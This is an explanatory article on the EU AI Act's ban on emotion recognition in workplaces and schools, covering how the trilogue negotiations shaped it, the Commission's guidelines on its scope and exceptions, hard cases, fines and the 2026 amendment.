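The best evidence of what happened in the trilogue is a text that the Council presented there and the German news site netzpolitik.org published in full. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* introduced it as the governments' demands. The Council text's clause on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(dc), prohibits the use of AI to infer people's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", but exempts systems intended for medical or safety purposes.

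The final Article 5(1)(f) has the same two settings and exception as the Council's version, down to the clumsy phrase "put in place or into the market". The main difference is that the Council's version prohibited only use. The final article, like Parliament's amendment, also prohibits placing such systems on the market or putting them into service for this purpose, so it applies to suppliers as well as employers and schools.

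The same paper lists "AI systems intended to be used for emotion recognition" as high-risk in any setting and marks the entry as a draft agreement. The Council would therefore have deleted the separate entries on police and border authorities, with the remark "now covered by biometrics". The final Act kept those entries for polygraphs and similar tools but removed the words on emotional states. The high-risk listing was roughly the Council's old position for police and border authorities, but for shops and advertisers it went well beyond the Council's 2022 text and came close to what Parliament had asked for. The negotiations narrowed the ban and widened the high-risk category.

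Henning's label of a wish list only partly fits emotion recognition. The co-rapporteurs' offices had included the same two settings in their compromise text five weeks earlier, so the governments did not surprise Parliament with them in December. But that text did not bind the other groups, and the matter seems to have still been in dispute. Board Stewardship's *EU Policymakers Nail Down Rules For AI Models*, an anonymous digest of press reports and a weak source, lists the scope of the emotion recognition ban among the disagreements at the time of the recess.

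Henning also cites Euractiv's account of a split among Parliament's negotiators. Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands, at least for a while. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish president of the social democratic group. Henning believes her party, which governed Spain, wanted to present a successful compromise. Benifei, who belonged to her group, opposed the demands. Parliament's side eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions.

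These stances concern the Council's package as a whole, which also covered facial recognition, biometric categorisation and predictive policing. They don't show that Tudorache or García Pérez wanted police to use emotion recognition, or that Benifei fought over that point in particular. The counter-list is not public. It may have included all four settings again, or whoever drew it up may have considered that point lost and concentrated on facial recognition. According to the first reports, Parliament did better on biometric categorisation, where the Council had wanted to let police sort people by race or religion if this was linked to a specific crime.

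### Who gave up the police and border bans

According to the documents, the change came between 14 June 2023, when Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in four settings, and 17 October, when the presidency put in writing the option of banning it in two. It is not clear from them who first suggested this. The presidency is the obvious candidate, since the option restored the Council's position on police and borders, and it had consulted the member states between 4 and 12 October. But its staff described these ideas as "landing zones" worked out at technical level, where officials from the Commission and Parliament also took part, so one of those officials could have raised the idea first.

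What Parliament got in return is just as unclear. It may have accepted the loss in exchange for the general high-risk entry, for tighter limits on live facial recognition or for other bans, such as the ban on untargeted scraping of facial images. The presidency presented all of these as parts of one package, and negotiators working on a package don't have to match each concession to a specific gain. Parliament may also have got nothing specific. The EPP had twice forced votes on facial recognition, campaigners had put most of their effort into it, and the negotiators spent much of the last day on it, so emotion recognition by police would have been comparatively easy to give up.

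### Reactions and adoption

Thierry Breton, the Commission's internal market chief, called the deal a "launchpad for EU startups and researchers" (Manila Bulletin, *EU strikes deal on landmark AI law*, 2023). He also said, in a statement quoted by Deutsch (2023), that the negotiators had spent a long time balancing the usefulness of AI for law enforcement against citizens' fundamental rights.

Campaigners thought the compromise struck the wrong balance. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska credited Parliament with having "fought hard to limit the damage" but called the package on biometric surveillance and profiling "at best lukewarm", as EDRi reported. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained more specifically that the text banned "only very limited use cases" of emotion recognition. That is fair when compared with the comprehensive ban campaigners had demanded, but the Commission's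 draft had banned no uses at all, and the complaint undersells a rule that covers most employees and pupils in the EU. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch criticised the governments, which in her view had backed "some of the most foolish systems" imaginable.

In October, before the deal, the trade association DigitalEurope dismissed a ban on emotion recognition as foolhardy, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut outs and broad mandates top issues*. After December, the remaining government resistance came from France, Germany and Italy, which had mainly objected to the rules on foundation models.

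Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. After Parliament's vote, ARTICLE 19's *EU* repeated the demand for a complete ban on the design, sale and use of emotion recognition. High-risk duties had replaced Parliament's proposed ban for police and border authorities. A 2026 amendment postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm ECIJA's *El Consejo da luz verde al ómnibus digital sobre IA*.

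## What Article 5(1)(f) forbids and what it leaves lawful

Article 5(1)(f) forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that infers people's emotions in workplaces or education institutions, unless the system has a medical or safety purpose. The Act does not define "emotions", "workplace" or "safety reasons", so much of the ban's scope depends on how authorities and courts interpret them.

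The European Commission published the most detailed interpretation of Article 5(1)(f) so far, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but most employers will probably treat them as binding until a court disagrees.

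### Weak science and unequal power

One of the two grounds the legislators gave for the ban in *Recital 44* is weak science. They wrote of the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition, the same three faults that Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reported in their 2019 review of research on faces. EPIC (2024), an American privacy group, explained the last two in a submission to the Dutch data protection authority, writing that no set of facial movements belongs to one emotion alone and that context and culture affect what an expression means.

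The other ground is the imbalance of power at work and in education. The Commission relies mostly on this ground to decide how far the ban reaches, for example when it extends the ban to job applicants.

### Which states count as emotions

Recital 18 lists eleven emotions, among them happiness, anger, shame and amusement. The European Commission treats the list as open, and a supplier can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "angry attitude". The Commission also applies the ban to software that measures employees' boredom or pupils' interest and attention. A school therefore may not use cameras to estimate how attentive and cheerful its pupils are, even if the teacher only wants to adjust the lesson.

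Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, because recital 18 classes them as physical states. It gives the example of software that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The distinction can be hard to apply. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that pain and fatigue also produce expressions that can be mistaken for emotions, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines distinguish moods from emotions.

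Stress is especially hard to classify. The Dutch authority summarised comments on the ban in *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition* (2025). Werner reports in *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (2025) that respondents were unsure whether the ban covers software that detects stress or fatigue from employees' faces. Recital 18 resolves this for fatigue but not for stress. The Commission generally treats stress monitoring at work as forbidden, without explaining whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. Its treatment of illness is also hard to follow. It says that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but that software for detecting depression at work remains prohibited. Perhaps it assumes that such software works by inferring low mood.

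Detecting a smile is not emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. The Commission's example is a television broadcaster that counts how often its presenters smile at the camera. The ban applies if the software infers that a presenter is happy, or that a shop assistant who doesn't smile is unhappy.

An EU employer that installed smile-activated doors like those in Canon's Chinese offices could argue that Article 5(1)(f) doesn't apply because the cameras detect smiles without inferring emotions. A court might answer that the employer wants the smile as a sign of good mood, but the outcome isn't obvious.

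### Whether the ban covers intentions

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only inferring emotions. The European Commission interprets the ban as also covering identification and intentions, to keep it consistent with the definition. The Dutch authority takes the same view, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

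The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the ban covers software that infers intentions, such as a system that predicts from an employee's face during video calls that she plans to resign. But the Forum is wrong to claim that recital 44 does not mention intentions. The recital mentions them when it describes the risks of discrimination and intrusion, though the sentence calling for the ban refers only to "the emotional state of individuals".

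The think tank's doubt still seems justified. The legislators had defined a term that included intentions but did not use it in the ban, and a court may be reluctant to widen a prohibition that carries large fines. The disagreement matters less for software that predicts a resignation by first inferring that the employee is unhappy, since the ban covers that inference on either reading.

### How the definition of biometric data changed

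The 2021 draft borrowed its definition of biometric data from EU data protection law, including the condition that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Access Now warned that year that this was a loophole. A supplier could have argued that its data identified nobody and that its product was therefore not an emotion recognition system.

Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller made a similar point that year in a study for the European Parliament, and proposed the wider category of "biometrics-based data". Parliament then used that term in its drafts. The Council kept "biometric data" but deleted the identification test from its definition. The final Act follows the Council's approach, which still gave Parliament most of what it had wanted from the wider term. Article 3(34) requires only that personal data result from technical processing of someone's physical,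 physiological or behavioural characteristics.

The argument continued after the change because, under recital 14, biometric data should be interpreted "in the light of" the data protection definition. The Dutch authority adopted that approach in October 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The Commission noted that the two definitions differ and concluded that the narrower one applies only under data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that the Commission seems to have disregarded recital 14, and adds that the narrower definition would exclude systems that cannot identify people.

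A Hungarian case shows how much the narrower definition could exclude. In 2022 the country's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection law by using AI to analyse customers' and employees' emotions from their voices, and ordered it to stop. But the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and did not explicitly classify them as biometric. If courts classified voice data the same way under the AI Act, the ban might not cover software that scores call-centre agents' voices, which is one of the Commission's own examples of a prohibited use.

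The Commission's reading is more convincing because a recital can hardly restore a condition that the legislators removed from the article. Recital 14 also mentions that biometric data can make it possible to recognise emotions.

### Why written text is outside the ban

Article 5(1)(f) does not contain the word "biometric". Read alone, it would forbid employers from using software that infers employees' moods from their emails. The European Commission limits the ban to biometric data, again for consistency with the definition. Recital 44 supports this limit, since it describes systems that infer people's emotions "on the basis of their biometric data". *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from the Danish digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), includes the same limit.

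The ban covers software that infers emotions from the rhythm of a person's typing, which is a characteristic of the body, but not software that infers them from the words alone. Article 5(1)(f) therefore forbids an employer to infer from the way an employee types that she is frustrated, but doesn't forbid it to infer the same thing from what she wrote, even though the consequences for her could be identical.

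Other laws may fill part of this gap. Data protection law still applies, and an EU directive on platform work, applicable from December 2026, bans platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. That ban applies whether or not the data is biometric, but it protects only platform workers, such as app-based couriers and drivers.

### Where work and education begin and end

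The Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual space where people do tasks that an employer or other organisation assigns them. It counts shops, cars and temporary sites as workplaces, and it interprets the ban as protecting contractors, trainees and volunteers as well as employees. The Dutch authority expressly includes working from home and distance learning. Recital 44 supports a broad reading because it refers to "situations related to the workplace and education", which is wider than the article's wording.

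The European Commission applies the ban to the whole hiring process and to probation, although applicants do not yet work for the company. It argues that the imbalance of power already exists at that stage. On this reading, software that rates applicants' expressions in video interviews is unlawful, though the 2021 draft would have allowed it as high-risk.

In education, the ban covers public and private institutions, pupils and students of any age, vocational schools and admission tests. A language-learning app that reads its users' emotions is lawful if people choose it for themselves, but not if a school requires its students to use it. During a remote exam, a university may track students' eyes to see whether they are looking at forbidden notes, but it may not use the same system to detect whether they are anxious.

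The Commission also allows some uses in training. A call centre may let an agent practise with emotion recognition if the results do not reach the human resources department and have no effect on her employment. Trainee actors and teachers may use it in role-play if it cannot affect their grades or certificates. This would probably also permit empathy training for doctors, an example given by Michel Valstar.

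This result is sensible but has little basis in the text of Article 5(1)(f), which makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons but not for training. A company that relies on the guidelines on this point risks a court reading the article more literally.

### The medical and safety exception

The European Commission reads the exception narrowly because the Act aims to give fundamental rights a high level of protection. The Commission limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot use the exception to look for signs that a cashier is about to steal. Even a permitted use must be strictly necessary, and the employer has to consider whether something less intrusive would work. The employer may not reuse the data for another purpose, such as judging performance.

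General monitoring of stress, burnout or well-being fails these tests. An employer can describe almost any emotional surveillance as concern for its employees' health, so a looser exception could undo much of the ban. The Commission also warns that continuous monitoring, such as through wearable devices, may increase stress. The Commission makes an exception where stress or a lack of concentration creates a specific danger, as it might for someone operating dangerous machinery or handling chemicals.

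The Commission also reads the exemption for medical reasons as covering assistive uses, including systems that help employees or students with autism or improve accessibility for blind or deaf people. This gives campaigners much of the assistive exemption they had wanted, but the reading is a little strained, since a device that describes a colleague's expression to a blind employee does not treat an illness.

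EPIC urged the Dutch authority to apply the ban without exceptions, but a national regulator can't remove an exception from an EU regulation. Article 2(11) of the Act does let member states adopt laws that protect workers better, and the Commission gives the example of a national law that forbids emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes. The clause does not mention pupils.

### Four hard cases

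A call centre may no longer use software to track its agents' anger, but it may still analyse its customers' voices, for example to help agents deal with impatient callers. The Future of Privacy Forum complains that the Commission's guidelines deal only superficially with systems that pick up both groups. For security cameras at a stadium, the Commission accepts that the analysis will inevitably include some staff, provided the system does not target them and the operator protects them from adverse effects. A call centre would have trouble relying on this reasoning if its software could separate the two voices and ignore the agent's. A call centre could also evaluate agents indirectly, by ranking them by how angry their callers become. The ban does not seem to cover this, because the software infers nothing about an agent's emotions, although the high-risk rules on monitoring workers' performance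 probably would.

A camera that warns a lorry driver when he is falling asleep detects fatigue, so it is outside the ban and does not need the safety exception. EPIC argued that emotion recognition is unnecessary for this purpose because other technology can monitor driving time, steering and swerving. That argument would matter if the camera also detected anger. The cab is a workplace, so the company would then need the safety exception and would have to show that less intrusive methods were not enough.

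A harder case is software that transcribes an employer's video calls and also rates each participant's mood. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers emotion recognition as a secondary function. In its guidelines, the Commission forbids monitoring the emotional tone of hybrid teams through voice and video, and it writes that a lawful exam system becomes unlawful if the school also uses it to detect emotions. An employer that uses the mood ratings would therefore probably break the law, whatever the product's main purpose. It is less certain whether the supplier would too, for example if it sold the product for many settings with the function switched off. If the software rated moods from the transcript alone, the exclusion for written text would probably apply.

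The fourth case is school software that predicts from a pupil's voice or gestures that he will turn violent. The Commission classes this as emotion recognition, giving the example of software that infers a student is "furious and about to become violent". The Future of Privacy Forum replies that fury is an emotion but that the coming violence looks more like an intention. Software that predicted violence without inferring anger might, on that reading, fall outside the ban. On the Commission's reading the ban would apply, but the school could invoke the safety exception because it would be trying to protect life and health.

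The school might thus be allowed to use the system under either reading, but the Commission's would require it to prove that the system was strictly necessary. EPIC reports that evidence for the accuracy of audio "aggression detection" is lacking, and without such evidence the school would struggle to show that it needs the system. It could also have staff supervise pupils instead.

### What the law requires outside the ban

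Emotion recognition remains lawful in shops, advertising, policing and border control, subject to other laws. Annex III, point 1(c), classifies emotion recognition systems as high-risk, including those that employers and schools use under the medical and safety exception. Article 50(3) also requires the organisation using a system to inform the people exposed to it, except where the law permits the system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. An advertising system that exploits a vulnerable person's distress, for instance, could violate the Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation.

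Fatigue detection and the analysis of written text are outside the definition of emotion recognition, so neither point 1(c) of Annex III nor the duty to inform under Article 50(3) applies to them. Another high-risk entry in Annex III may still apply if an employer uses them to evaluate workers.

The Dutch authority remains uneasy about lawful uses of emotion recognition. In July 2025 it called the technology "dubious and risky" and asked for strict regulation, MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is ‘risky,’ Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) reported. The authority's examples included customer service and smartwatches.

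### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendment

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator's *Prohibited practices*. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply six months later. According to Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)*, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. This is slightly more than in the 2021 draft.

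Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act and have since adopted the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the reasons for the amendment. The only changes to Article 5 it describes are new bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. It mentions no change to the ban on emotion recognition.

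The amendment postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under a grace period, a supplier that lawfully put a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the supplier significantly changes the design. A shop might therefore use an older emotion recognition product for years after 2027 without the high-risk safeguards.

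The duty to inform people under Article 50(3) does not seem to have been delayed. The recitals describe extra time under Article 50 only for labelling AI-generated content, so the duty should have applied since 2 August 2026. A shop therefore has to tell customers that it is analysing their emotions, but the system's supplier does not have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight until December 2027.

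Regulators could act against emotion recognition at work even before the ban. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority fined the bank under data protection law and stressed that employees are vulnerable because of their subordinate position. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Article 5(1)(f) rests on similar reasoning. The Hungarian authority, however, called for a separate balancing of interests for employees. Under the AI Act, an employer without a medical or safety reason cannot defend the practice by showing that its benefits outweigh the harm.
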